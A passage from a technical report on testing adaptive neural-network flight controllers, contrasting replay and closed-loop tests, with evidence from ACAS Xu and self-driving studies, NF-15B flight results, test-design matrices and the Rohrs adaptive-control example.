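| 0.2 s | 1.0 | Overshoots to −0.5; each cycle is about a fifth the size of the last |
| 0.3 s | 1.5 | Overshoots to −1; each cycle is about an eighth smaller than the last |
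| 0.4 s | 2.0 | Overshoots to −1.5; each cycle is almost twice the size of the last |

A replay test cannot reveal this limit. If engineers delay the constant recording by T seconds, the weight follows the same straight line, starting T seconds later, whether T is below or above 0.31 s.

Replaying a recording of a successful flight does not help either. In the closed loop with a = 5 and no delay, the error falls from 1 to zero, and the area under its curve is 0.2. Replaying that error moves the weight by −5 × 0.2 = −1, from 2 to the correct value of 1, so the component passes. It would pass the same test even if its next aircraft had a delay of 0.4 s, which makes the closed loop diverge. Replay can also make a good design look bad. With a = 10, the same recording moves the weight by −2, to 0, which looks like a serious overshoot. In a closed loop without delay, that setting would settle twice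 as fast as a = 5.

On the NF-15B, the exchange between the two computers alone took 0.05 to 0.06 s. In this simple model, a delay of 0.06 s would allow values of a up to about 26 per second, but actuators, sensors and the pilot's reactions add to the delay. The value of a also changes in flight. The input B multiplies the error in the NF-15B's update rule and the weight in the network's output, so the effective a grows with the square of B. If a stick movement doubles an input and nothing else changes, a becomes four times as large and the loop tolerates only a quarter of the delay.

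### Proofs about single networks in ACAS Xu

Fixed networks have only the feedback loop through the aircraft, but that loop is enough to make system results differ from component results. A well-studied case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It gives one of five instructions: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design stored these instructions in a table of about 2 gigabytes, too large for much avionics hardware. Researchers compressed an early version into 45 small neural networks that take up about 5 megabytes. The system switches between the networks based on its previous instruction and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude.

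Much of the research on these networks concerned properties of a single output, such as the requirement that the network command a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) describes how researchers used the program Reluplex to prove such properties for the early networks. Such a proof covers every input in a continuous range, which no number of replay tests can do. But it concerns only one instruction at one instant, and avoiding a collision takes a series of instructions and an aircraft that can carry them out in time.

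Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They divided all possible near-collisions (less than 500 feet apart horizontally, at the same altitude) into about 1.27 million groups. They worked backwards from each group, second by second, to check whether an encounter could begin outside the system's range of about 10 nautical miles and end in that group. To make this possible, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. They then replayed any unsafe encounter on the original networks without rounding.

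The method usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in these encounters too. In one, the network commanded a turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, which satisfied the property about commanding a turn, but its own aircraft was too slow to avoid a near-collision. In another, the intruder was approaching from behind, and the aircraft was already moving out of its path when the system turned it back into the intruder's path. In a third, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. The two values describe the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

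Random closed-loop simulation would have found some of these cases, but slowly. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch averaged about 17 near-collisions, or one in roughly 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch, or one in about 21 million.

A closed-loop proof is relevant to collisions, but it applies only to the conditions it covers. In another closed-loop analysis, *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues defined ten encounters at equal altitude, involving five of the 45 networks and the switching between them, and proved that the aircraft stayed safely apart in all ten. This is compatible with Bak and Tran's result because each proof covers a limited region of starting positions,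 for example 5,000 feet either way along one axis and 200 feet along the other, while Bak and Tran searched the full range of speeds and angles.

Better compression would not remove the problem either. Working with simplified, open-source versions of the system, Christensen and colleagues combined each network with a small table that stores the correct instruction wherever the network is wrong. The combination matches the original table at every grid point, although the networks alone could be wrong for up to 3 percent of the data. This is about as strong as a component result can be, but if the original table gives an instruction that leads to a collision, the combination will reproduce it.

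### Steering networks: recorded images and simulated roads

The ACAS Xu studies show that the gap exists. Studies of self-driving cars give some idea of its size, because researchers have tested the same networks in both replay and closed-loop tests on many scenarios. They usually call replay tests "offline" or "open-loop" and closed-loop tests "online".

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three fixed networks that steer a car from camera images. They generated 90 scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic. In the replay test, each network received images from a drive along the correct path and passed if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about 1 metre of the lane's centre. They chose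 2.5 degrees because, at 30 km/h, a constant error of this size takes a car about 1 metre off course in 2.7 s.

The two tests disagreed in 41, 57 and 54 of the 90 scenarios for the three networks. In all but two of these 152 disagreements, the network passed the replay test and failed the closed-loop test. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1 degree for every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane because small errors in the same direction had added up. With a constant steering error, the sideways distance grows roughly with the square of time, so a 1-degree error would take about 4.3 s to move the car 1 metre sideways, compared with 2.7 s for a 2.5-degree error.

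Taken together, the three networks failed the closed-loop test almost as often when they had passed the replay test as they did overall. They failed 224 of the 270 closed-loop runs (83 percent), including 150 of the 194 (77 percent) in which they had passed the replay test. The networks had learned from recordings made in sunshine, and many scenarios included rain, snow or fog, so the high failure rate is weak evidence of how they would perform in normal driving.

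Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (*Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, 2023) repeated an earlier version of this study and disputed its main conclusion. They objected that averaging the error over a whole drive hides a few bad seconds among many good ones. They also pointed out that the correct steering angles came from an autopilot that had followed a different path from the network's car, and so had seen different images. In their own experiment, they used only the three seconds before the car left the road and took the correct angle for each image from the most similar image in the training data.

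With these changes, the two kinds of test agreed in simulation in 94 percent of cases for one network and 100 percent for the other. On a small physical car, they agreed in more than 80 percent of cases for each network. When Stocco and colleagues went back to averaging over the whole drive, the replay measure again missed many of the failures.

This result shows that the steering errors could be measured, but not that a replay test could have predicted the failures. The 3 s before a failure can be identified only after the network has driven the car off the road, and the images in that window exist only because of the network's earlier steering. The method is a good way to explain a failure that a closed-loop test has already found.

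### What later driving studies add

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly looked for better replay measures. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared measures on longer and more complex simulated routes and found an even weaker relationship with closed-loop driving than earlier studies reported. One reason is that recorded drives are mostly uneventful, so an average barely reflects the rare moments that matter. They then gave more weight to errors on images where the network was uncertain, which they judged by how much its output varied when they randomly switched off parts of it. This improved the correlation by over 13 percent.

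How well replay results predict closed-loop driving depends heavily on the measure used. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for driving systems that other researchers had tested both in replay and in the closed loop. They calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if they have opposite orders, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. For seven systems, the correlation between path error and closed-loop driving score was only −0.36 (a good measure of error would be close to −1). For eight systems, a replay score that ignored path error and combined collisions, road departures, progress and similar criteria reached 0.90. Even so, the system in third place on this score came fifth in the closed loop, where it lost points for driving too slowly. With so few systems, the exact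 correlations are uncertain. *DriveE2E* (2025) similarly reports that, among five systems, the best in replay was not the best in the closed loop, although the worst was the same in both.

These comparisons relied mainly on simulated driving. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a full-size Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre street. They disturbed the camera or laser-scanner data in 72 ways, first in a recording and then, where the computers were fast enough, while the car was driving itself. Some disturbances that had little effect in the recorded test caused failures on the road. One image filter produced a low average steering error, but the car hit an obstacle near the end of the route when the filter was at its highest strength. Simulated raindrops produced an error eight times as large, but the car completed the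 route.

A component may pass on its average score yet fail in the whole system because an average over frames is the same whether missed detections are spread out or come at the worst moment. In the laser-scanner results, the software still found 94 percent of the objects in the recording on average with a certain kind of added noise, but the car failed on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked vehicles briefly vanished and reappeared from one frame to the next, which could keep the planning software from settling on a path.

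The raindrop result shows that a loop can also make up for component errors. *MoDitector* (2025) provides further evidence. It added random errors to the outputs of individual modules in a driving system, and moderate errors caused the whole system to fail in at most 17 percent of runs. An error that pushes a car left and then right may cancel out, and the next image gives the software a chance to correct it. Component tests can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

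The general explanation, given in the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that a replay test measures a system's performance in situations that an expert driver encountered, while a closed-loop test measures it in situations that its own actions create. This explanation also applies to flight control, and more strongly to an adaptive network, because the network's earlier actions determine its weights as well as its inputs. The failure rates from these studies do not transfer, because in flight control the inputs are a handful of sensor signals and the controller corrects a measured error many times a second.

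The name of a test level does not show whether the loop was closed, that is, whether the component's output could change its next input. Readers of a test report should therefore check this. In the Passat study, "hardware-in-the-loop" meant replaying recorded data on the car's computers, mainly to measure processing times. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* and warn that such labels do not specify which parts are real and which are simulated.

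### When component results carry over

Under some conditions, engineers can combine separate results for the component and the aircraft into a conclusion about the whole loop. One method is assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part comes with a promise that holds as long as its inputs stay within stated limits. Take two promises with invented numbers:

- Network: if the pitch-rate error stays within 4 degrees per second, the correction stays within 10 degrees per second squared.
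- Aircraft: if the correction stays within 10 degrees per second squared, the pitch-rate error stays within 3 degrees per second.

If the error starts within 4 degrees per second, the first correction is within its limit. The aircraft then keeps the error within 3 degrees per second, so the next correction is also within its limit, and the same holds at every later step. The argument isn't circular because each correction depends only on errors that the sensors have already measured. But if a damaged aircraft keeps the error only within 5 degrees per second, the argument fails. The guarantees for the correction and the aircraft may both still be true, but they no longer establish anything about the loop, because the first covers errors only up to 4 degrees per second.

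The method therefore requires a complete list of assumptions, and someone has to show that the rest of the system, including the damaged airframe and the pilot, meets each one. In the first of the ACAS Xu encounters above, the missing assumption was that the aircraft could turn away in time. Bak and Tran proved that the version with rounded inputs was safe if the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and they found a near-collision with the original networks.

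An adaptive network makes the first promise harder to obtain. A verification program can search for a fixed network's largest output over a range of inputs, but for an adaptive network the promise has to cover every set of weights it might learn. Hard limits on the weights give a bound on the output, though often a very loose one. The NF-15B's pitch network adds seven products of an input and a weight. If each input stays between −1 and 1 and each weight between −5 and 5 (the invented limit from the sample requirements), the output can't exceed 35. That bound is certain, but it is useful only if the aircraft can tolerate any correction up to 35, in any order and at any moment. Tighter limits make this easier to show, but they leave the network less able to compensate for a real failure.

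Small-gain reasoning replaces the promises with two numbers, the gain of the network and the gain of the rest of the loop. A part's gain here is the largest ratio of its output size to its input size. If the product of the gains around the loop is less than 1, disturbances cannot build up. Suppose the network's gain is 0.5 and that of the rest of the loop is 1.6. Their product is 0.8, so a disturbance of 1 returns as at most 0.8, then 0.64, and so on, for a total of at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. This holds for any delay because the calculation ignores timing. Ignoring timing also makes the test strict, since many stable loops have a product above 1 and the test is inconclusive for them.

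The single-weight example is one of these. A constant error makes the weight drift without limit, as the replay test showed, so the ratio of output to input has no upper bound. The example therefore cannot meet the small-gain condition, even though the closed loop is stable for delays up to 0.31 s.

The damping term in the NF-15B's rule stops the drift, but the network's gain still depends on how large the error signal is and how long it lasts. In the earlier worked step, where the input B was 0.6, a steady positive error signal of any size eventually brings the weight to −3, which contributes −1.8 to the output. For an error signal of 4, the output is 0.45 times the size of the input. For an error signal of 0.1, if that lies outside the dead zone, it is 18 times the size, and the gain of the rest of the loop would have to be below about 0.06. Engineers who ran a short test with large errors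 could therefore measure a much smaller gain than the network would have on a long flight with small errors.

In both methods, the guarantee about the aircraft must also hold after the failure the network is meant to handle. A jammed stabilator or damaged wing changes the gain of the rest of the control loop just as it triggers learning. Designing the update rule around a stability proof can address part of this problem, but the proof depends on further assumptions.

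### What component tests are good for

Component tests remain worthwhile because they need little time and equipment. Ul Haq and colleagues needed about 350 hours to simulate about 700 scenarios, or half an hour each. A replay test needs only the network and a file, and engineers can repeat it after every code change. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also describes tests on recorded data as reproducible and light on resources, but notes that they cannot measure accumulating errors or recovery. Flight-control simulations are usually faster than those that generate camera images, so component tests have a smaller advantage for aircraft, but the advantage grows again when testing moves to a real-time simulator with a pilot.

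A small component is also easier to analyse completely. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues studied a fixed Boeing network that predicts whether a landing aircraft will collide with a vehicle on the ground. For each of 100 sample situations, they either proved that small changes in the inputs could not alter the decision or found a change that did. Each answer took less than half a second on average. By changing one input at a time, they found that the decision was most sensitive to the ground vehicle's speed. They regard network size as the biggest obstacle to such proofs and expect it to matter even more for whole systems in a closed loop.

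A failed component test can be more informative than a passed one. In the steering study by Ul Haq and colleagues, the networks failed the replay test 76 times and also failed the closed-loop test in 74 of those cases. The Passat and *MoDitector* results show that this pattern does not always hold, but a large component error is a good reason to stop and investigate before running tests that need more resources.

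Component tests are also better for finding the cause of a failure. In a closed loop, a fault in one place soon disturbs every signal, and engineers can't easily tell which disturbance came first. Researchers located the faulty exponential function in NASA's research model by analysing the roll network alone, with inputs recorded in a closed-loop run. The same procedure works for any failure found in a closed-loop test, provided the recording includes the network's weights at the start of the run, because the fault might not appear with other weights.

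## Test-design errors in the inputs, the starting weights and the order of manoeuvres

A closed-loop simulation avoids the main weakness of a replay test, but engineers still choose the starting weights, the pilot's inputs, the order of the manoeuvres and the length of each run. With an adaptive network, these choices also determine what the weights become. A series of runs can therefore pass because the weights were nearly the same in every run.

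### Resetting the weights before every run

The simplest procedure is to set all the weights to zero before each run. This makes the runs independent and easy to repeat, but it tests only a network that the pilot has just switched on. After three hours of flying, the network may have weights that no run has covered.

Jacklin and colleagues use a simple graph to show why the starting point matters. It plots the error against a single parameter, and the curve has two valleys, one deeper than the other. A steepest-descent rule always moves the parameter downhill, so in their example the parameter reaches the bottom of the shallower valley and stays there. The same rule would have found the correct value if it had started to the right of the deeper valley. Real networks have dozens of parameters, often more than the controlled system has degrees of freedom, so they usually have many such local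 solutions.

The NF-15B's networks are plain weighted sums. For a fixed set of data, the squared error of a weighted sum has no local minima above its lowest value, but many combinations of weights can reach that value. For example, a network might have two inputs, B1 and B2, whose weights should both be 1. A manoeuvre that varies only B1, with B2 at zero, will correct the first weight and leave the second unchanged. Weights that start at (0, 0) end at (1, 0), and weights that start at (0, 3) end at (1, 3). Both runs pass, but if both inputs then equal 1, the first network gives 1 and the second gives 4, when the correct output is 2. A dead zone allows even more combinations, because any weights that keep the error inside it will stay as they are.

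Engineers can check whether a result depends on the starting weights by repeating the run with different ones and comparing the results. Good starting weights can be saved from earlier simulated flights, including long flights without a failure and flights in which the network adapted to a different failure. The network is certain to be able to reach these saved weights, but it may not be able to reach random values.

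Starting with the weights at zero still needs its own tests, because the controller may restart in flight. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, calls this a valid concern about predictability. A realistic restart test sets the weights to zero while a damaged aircraft is manoeuvring. It should also cover the fixed controller's accumulated error, which may or may not return to zero at the same moment.

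### Why the software is still deterministic

The software is still deterministic. At each step, the update rule calculates the new weights from the present weights and inputs, so two runs that start with the same weights and receive the same inputs at each step will have the same weights throughout. Jacklin attributes the uncertainty to the learning environment, because nobody knows in advance how the aircraft will be damaged or flown.

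Besides the weights, the starting state includes the error integral, the contents of any filters and, in a closed-loop simulation, the aircraft's motion and the seed of the random-number generator that produces the turbulence. If two supposedly identical runs differ, the test has probably failed to restore one of these.

Another possible cause is the way the computer schedules its work. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) point out in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a report for the FAA, that programs running several threads at once may access shared memory in a different order each time. The same inputs can then produce different outputs, even in software that does not learn.

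Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that engineers can predict an adaptive system's performance only if they know its learning history. They also note that once the system has learned, its exact internal state is unknown, so it is difficult to state the expected output of a test. In simulation, engineers can avoid this problem by saving the complete state at the start of every run and starting the design model from that state to calculate the expected output.

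### Inputs from which the network can learn too little

A network can learn the correct weight for an input only if that input varies. Control engineers call inputs persistently exciting if they keep varying in enough different ways to determine all the weights. The manoeuvre that moved only B1 does not meet this condition. Neither does a manoeuvre in which B1 and B2 are always equal, because it determines only the sum of the two weights.

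The 487 runs by Thompson and colleagues had a similar limitation. In each run, the simulated pilot made one set of doublets, moving the controls one way and then the other, in all three axes at the same time. This was enough to expose a numerical fault. But if a network receives commands from several axes that always rise and fall together, it can give one too much weight and another too little without producing an error until the pilot moves the controls in only one axis. Tests should therefore include manoeuvres in each axis alone as well as in combination. The problem also arose on the real aircraft. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) reports that NASA later changed the inputs to the NF-15B's networks, partly because they were too closely correlated.

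Good control can itself remove the variation that a network needs. Jacklin considers a controller that learns the relation

Δu = T·Δy

where Δy is a change in the aircraft's response, Δu is the change in control needed to produce it, and T is the value to be learned (a matrix in a real system). Once the aircraft flies steadily, Δu and Δy shrink towards zero, but the sensor noise in the measured Δy stays the same size. The standard formula for fitting a line to such data shows the effect. With many measurements and independent noise, a least-squares fit gives

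estimated T = true T × S/(S + N)

where S is the variance of the real changes in response and N is the variance of the noise. If the real changes are typically ten times as large as the noise, S is 100 times N and the estimate is 99 percent of the true value. If they are equal, the estimate is half the true value. If the real changes are a tenth as large as the noise, it is 1 percent. This agrees with the warning by Jacklin and colleagues that a system left to learn in these conditions tends towards a matrix of zeros. When the pilot next manoeuvres, the controller will respond far too weakly.

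Direct adaptation does not estimate T, but noise can still move its weights. *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (2026) notes that some update rules reduce the tracking error to zero without noise, but perform poorly or become unstable with it. Testing such a rule in a simulation with perfect sensors would therefore give a misleading pass.

A laboratory experiment shows how a test that ends too early can miss parameter drift. Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026), in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, clamped a half-metre aluminium beam at one end and shook it 20 times a second. An adaptive controller, which was not a neural network, used a second shaker to cancel the vibration. It worked at first, but as it kept adapting, its parameters drifted and the vibration control deteriorated.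 When they froze the parameters after the average vibration had fallen below a threshold, the controller continued to work well. A test that stopped at the first good result would have passed the controller with or without the freeze. They found the same pattern in simulation, but they had chosen conditions that encouraged drift, so the simulation does not indicate how common drift is.

The NF-15B had three of the usual protections against drift: a dead zone, weight limits and a damping term. Paredes Salazar and Goel list a drawback of each. A dead zone responds to the error at one instant, so it works poorly with oscillating signals. Weight limits require engineers to know the acceptable range in advance, and damping can bias the weights. Bosworth, however, reports in *F-15 IFCS* that turbulence and sensor noise in flight did not impair learning. His detailed flight results come from sequences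 of deliberate manoeuvres, so they provide less evidence about hours of quiet cruise.

### Test signals that are absent in service

The usual remedy for too little variation is to add a small probing signal to the control command. For example, *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) uses a simulated controller that learns in flight and adds three sine waves to the control-surface deflection, with amplitudes of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 degrees and frequencies of 1, 3 and 5 cycles per second. The signal makes the control less smooth until it fades. But according to *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026), if the signal fades before the estimates have converged, they cannot converge afterwards.

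If engineers use such a signal in the test but not in the aircraft, the network has better information in the test than it will have in service. They can find out how much the result depended on the signal by repeating the run without it and changing nothing else. If the signal will also be used in service, it is part of the controller, and the tests must cover its effects on the ride, the actuators and the structure.

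The alternative to probing signals is to stop learning when there is little to learn from. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest a dead band on the inputs, or a statistical check that allows updates only when the inputs vary enough. Jacklin and colleagues regard both probing signals and switching learning off as ad hoc fixes that are very difficult to verify analytically. Switching learning off also adds a test case in which a control surface jams while learning is off.

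### Why the order of manoeuvres matters

The two-weight network can also show the effect of manoeuvre order. Suppose manoeuvre P moves only B1 and manoeuvre Q moves both inputs equally. Each manoeuvre lasts long enough for the network to remove its error, and the rule changes each weight in proportion to its input. The correct weights are again (1, 1), and the network starts at (0, 0).

With Q first, the weights go to (1, 1). P then produces no error, so the weights don't change. With P first, the weights go to (1, 0). Q then produces an output of 1 instead of 2, so the update adds 0.5 to each weight, which gives (1.5, 0.5). The network's output for Q is now correct, but its output for P, which it had already learned, is 50 percent too high. Repeating the pair halves the remaining weight error each time, so a longer test would eventually hide the difference between the two orders.

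Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, analyse the general case for models that, like this one, are linear in their weights:

new weight error = P × old weight error

Here the matrix P (not the manoeuvre P) removes the part of the weight error that the current task can reveal and leaves the rest. Earlier researchers had proved that with tasks in random order, the average error falls towards zero as the number of tasks grows. Tsipory and colleagues constructed sets of tasks for which a seemingly sensible order leaves a large error, however many tasks there are, if each occurs only once. In that order, each task differs as much as possible from the one before. On randomly generated data, learning was faster with this order than with random order. The theory concerns machine-learning tasks that share an exact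 solution, but it gives engineers a good reason not to rely on one fixed order of manoeuvres.

### The NF-15B flights with a destabilised aircraft

Bosworth provides flight evidence on both order and length. To simulate a destabilising failure, the team multiplied the canards' normal response to angle of attack by a factor. A factor of 1 meant no change, and more negative values made the aircraft less stable. The team made the failure more severe in steps and flew without adaptation before engaging the network. By the time of the report, they had reached −1.75 without adaptation and −1.5 with it.

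At each setting, the pilot flew the same sequence:

1. Raps (short, sharp control inputs) in pitch, roll and yaw, to check the damping of structural vibrations.
2. Doublets in pitch, roll and yaw, to measure the aerodynamic response.
3. Pitch and bank angle captures, in which the pilot moves to a chosen angle and holds it, to assess handling.
4. Full 360-degree rolls to the left and right with the stick halfway over, to check structural loads.
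5. Wind-up turns, which tighten gradually, to the left and right up to 3 g, also for loads.
6. The same turns up to 4 g.
7. A pitch frequency sweep, in which the pilot moves the stick back and forth faster and faster, to measure stability.

The sequence also trained the network, so the sweep measured an aircraft whose weights reflected the six steps before it.

The sweep provided the data for two stability margins. The gain margin is the factor, in decibels, by which the strength of the control loop can change before the aircraft becomes unstable. It is negative here because the danger from this failure was that the loop would be too weak. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that the loop can have and still be stable.

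| Canard multiplier | Gain margin without adaptation | Gain margin with adaptation | Phase margin without adaptation | Phase margin with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −5.3 dB | −6.3 dB | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | −3.1 dB | −6.5 dB | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | −2.5 dB | −4.6 dB | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | −1.7 dB | −5.0 dB | 17.4° | 46.3° |
| −1.75 | −0.6 dB | Not flown | 12.4° | Not flown |

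At −1.5, the loop would have become unstable if its gain had fallen by about 18 percent without adaptation, or about 44 percent with it. Adaptation raised the phase margin from 17.4 to 46.3 degrees, but the tolerable delay, calculated by dividing the phase margin in radians by the frequency at which it applies, rose only from about 0.15 s to about 0.21 s. The delay rose less because the network had strengthened the loop and so made it faster, and a given delay causes more phase lag in a faster loop.

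The aircraft also followed its reference model more closely with adaptation, but it still did not meet the stricter goal of keeping the differences too small for pilots to notice.

### A measurement that changed the weights

The weights recorded during these flights show how much the result depended on the manoeuvres. Inserting the failure changed all the weights at once, and each manoeuvre changed them further whenever the errors left the dead zone. The weight on the proportional error changed most consistently with the size of the failure. This weight and the one on the pilot's command tended to settle, apart from a large change during the sweep. For the larger failures, Bosworth could not say that the weights on the integral error and the angle of attack had converged.

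The angle-of-attack weight is direct evidence of an order effect. The pushover at the end of the wind-up turns reduced its size, while the sweep tended to increase it, so its final value depended on which manoeuvre came last.

The sweep was meant to measure the system, but it also caused a large change in the network's weights. The aircraft cannot follow very rapid stick movements and is not expected to, but the network still adjusted its weights to reduce the resulting error. The pilot repeated the sweep with the canard multiplier at −1.5 without resetting the weights. They continued to change, and the weight on the pilot's command reached its lower limit of −0.5. The loop gain rose further, which reduced the high-frequency gain margin, the amount by which the gain can increase before the aircraft becomes unstable. Bosworth warns that this could eventually set off structural vibrations.

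After the second sweep, the aircraft matched the reference model better, but a resonance had begun to appear at about 15 radians per second, or 2.4 cycles per second. A test that scored only tracking would have missed this. The table of margins does not show the loss of margin either, because it gives only the low-frequency gain margin, which improves as the loop gets stronger. The update rule had no measurement of either margin and would have responded only once oscillations began.

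The rapid part of the sweep would not occur in normal flight, but Bosworth notes that a gust, a collision-avoidance manoeuvre or abrupt flying after a failure might have a similar effect. The *F-15 IFCS* project slides likewise report that the only safety disengagements came after very aggressive pilot inputs. Tests should therefore include sweeps and other abrupt inputs for training as well as measurement.

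In a simulation, engineers can pause the run, copy its complete state, freeze the weights in the copy and perform the sweep there. The original run then continues unaffected. Engineers cannot do this in flight, but they can freeze the weights during the sweep if the software allows it.

### What frozen weights can show

Gain and phase margins are defined for a system whose properties stay constant, so Bosworth calculated them for the NF-15B by fixing each weight at its average over the sweep, a choice he says he made "somewhat arbitrarily". The margins describe the aircraft during that sweep, and the second sweep showed that they could change soon afterwards.

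Averaging can also hide the worst moment. Suppose the loop gain rises from 1 to 2 during a sweep, and the aircraft becomes unstable at 2.2. The gain margin is 3.3 dB at the average gain of 1.5, but only 0.8 dB at the end of the sweep. With several weights, their averages may form a combination that never occurred.

Freezing the weights also removes the feedback loop through the update rule. In the earlier example with one weight, a long enough delay made the error oscillate with growing amplitude. If that weight were frozen, the error would stay constant whatever the delay. Good margins at every frozen set of weights therefore do not rule out an oscillation caused by learning.

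Bosworth still had evidence for calling the approximation reasonable. He calculated the closed-loop response using the weights from several times and compared the results with the response measured in flight while the weights were changing. The calculated curves lay on either side of the measured one. This supports using frozen weights to describe that sweep, but not to predict the margins after further manoeuvres. It is safer to calculate the margins at many points in each run and report the lowest and when it occurred. Separate runs with learning active are still needed to look for oscillations.

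### A test matrix for history effects

The following matrix varies the starting state, the order and the length for one failure at one flight condition. It uses the first six steps of the NF-15B sequence, labelled A to F, and moves the frequency sweep to frozen copies. The settings are illustrative.

| Factor | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Zero weights; weights saved after a long undamaged flight; weights saved after adapting to another failure; restart from zero 5 s after the failure | 4 |
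| Order | ABFCED, BCADFE, CDBEAF, DECFBA, EFDACB, FAEBDC | 6 |
| Length | One pass; ten passes; one pass, an hour of level flight and another pass | 3 |
| Noise and turbulence | Five different random sequences | 5 |

Six manoeuvres have 720 possible orders, and testing them all would take 4 × 720 × 3 × 5 = 43,200 runs. The six orders in the table place every manoeuvre once in each position and once directly after each of the others. Testing only these six orders reduces the total to 4 × 6 × 3 × 5 = 360 runs.

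If one pass takes 5 minutes, the three lengths take 5, 50 and 70 minutes. Each length has 120 runs, so the total is 120 × 125 = 15,000 minutes, or 250 hours of simulated flight. A 16-core computer that simulates ten times faster than real time on each core would take just over an hour and a half. Repeating the runs for each of five failures at each of three flight conditions would take about a day.

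Every combination should use the same five random sequences, so that engineers can compare two runs that differ in only one factor. If changing only the order turns a pass into a failure, the network depends on its history in a way that matters. In the ten-pass runs, the weights should change less with each pass. The six orders do not cover every effect of three or more manoeuvres in a row, so any spare computer time is best used to test random orders.

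## Test-design errors in the simulated aircraft, the thresholds and the scoring

The runs in that matrix have different histories, but all 360 use the same simulated aircraft, dead zones and scoring. A mistake in any of these affects every run, so the results can be consistent across runs and still be wrong about the real aircraft.

### A fast mode missing from the simulation

An update rule with a stability proof can still fail on a real plant that violates the proof's assumptions. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) contains the best-known example. By about 1980, researchers had proved that several adaptive rules reduce the tracking error to zero. In effect, the proofs required the controlled plant to lag its input by no more than a quarter of a cycle at every frequency, but real plants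 lag by more than that when the input is fast enough.

In the example, the designer believes that the plant is

y = [2/(s + 1)]·u

where u is the control command, y is the output and s stands for differentiation with respect to time. The output approaches its final value with a time constant of 1 s. The real plant has an extra factor:

y = [2/(s + 1)]·[229/(s² + 30s + 229)]·u

This factor is a fast mode like one an actuator might add. It leaves the steady output unchanged, has almost no tendency to oscillate, and for slow inputs acts like a delay of about 0.13 s. Most engineers would consider it harmless.

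The controller has two adaptive weights, one on the output and one on the command r:

u = ky·y + kr·r

ky′ = y·e and kr′ = r·e

Here e is the desired output, which comes from the reference model 3/(s + 3), minus the actual output. Without the fast mode, the correct weights would be ky = −1 and kr = 1.5. Rohrs and colleagues started them at −0.65 and 1.14. With frozen weights, the complete plant is stable for any ky between about −17 and 0.5, so a large error in ky seems tolerable.

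They then applied the command r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t). At 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second, the output lags the command by exactly half a cycle, so it falls when the command rises. The rule responds to the error by raising kr, which makes the inverted output larger, increases the error and raises kr further. The output and the weights grew steadily and then diverged within a 20 s run, although the weights were still in the range that would be stable if frozen. With a similar command at 8 radians per second, the weights settled.

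Disturbances caused a slower failure. With a constant command of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin(8t) in the measured output, the output seemed to settle, but ky kept drifting for several minutes until the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect. According to Rohrs and colleagues, the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. If one disturbance takes nine minutes to destabilise the loop, another a tenth as large will take 15 hours, and the loop would pass a short test in either case.

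### What the remedies cost

In a commentary printed after the paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström gave a different explanation. A constant command provides only enough information to determine one weight, so two weights can drift together along a line of equally good combinations until they are too large. Åström expected no trouble if the command varied slowly enough and widely enough.

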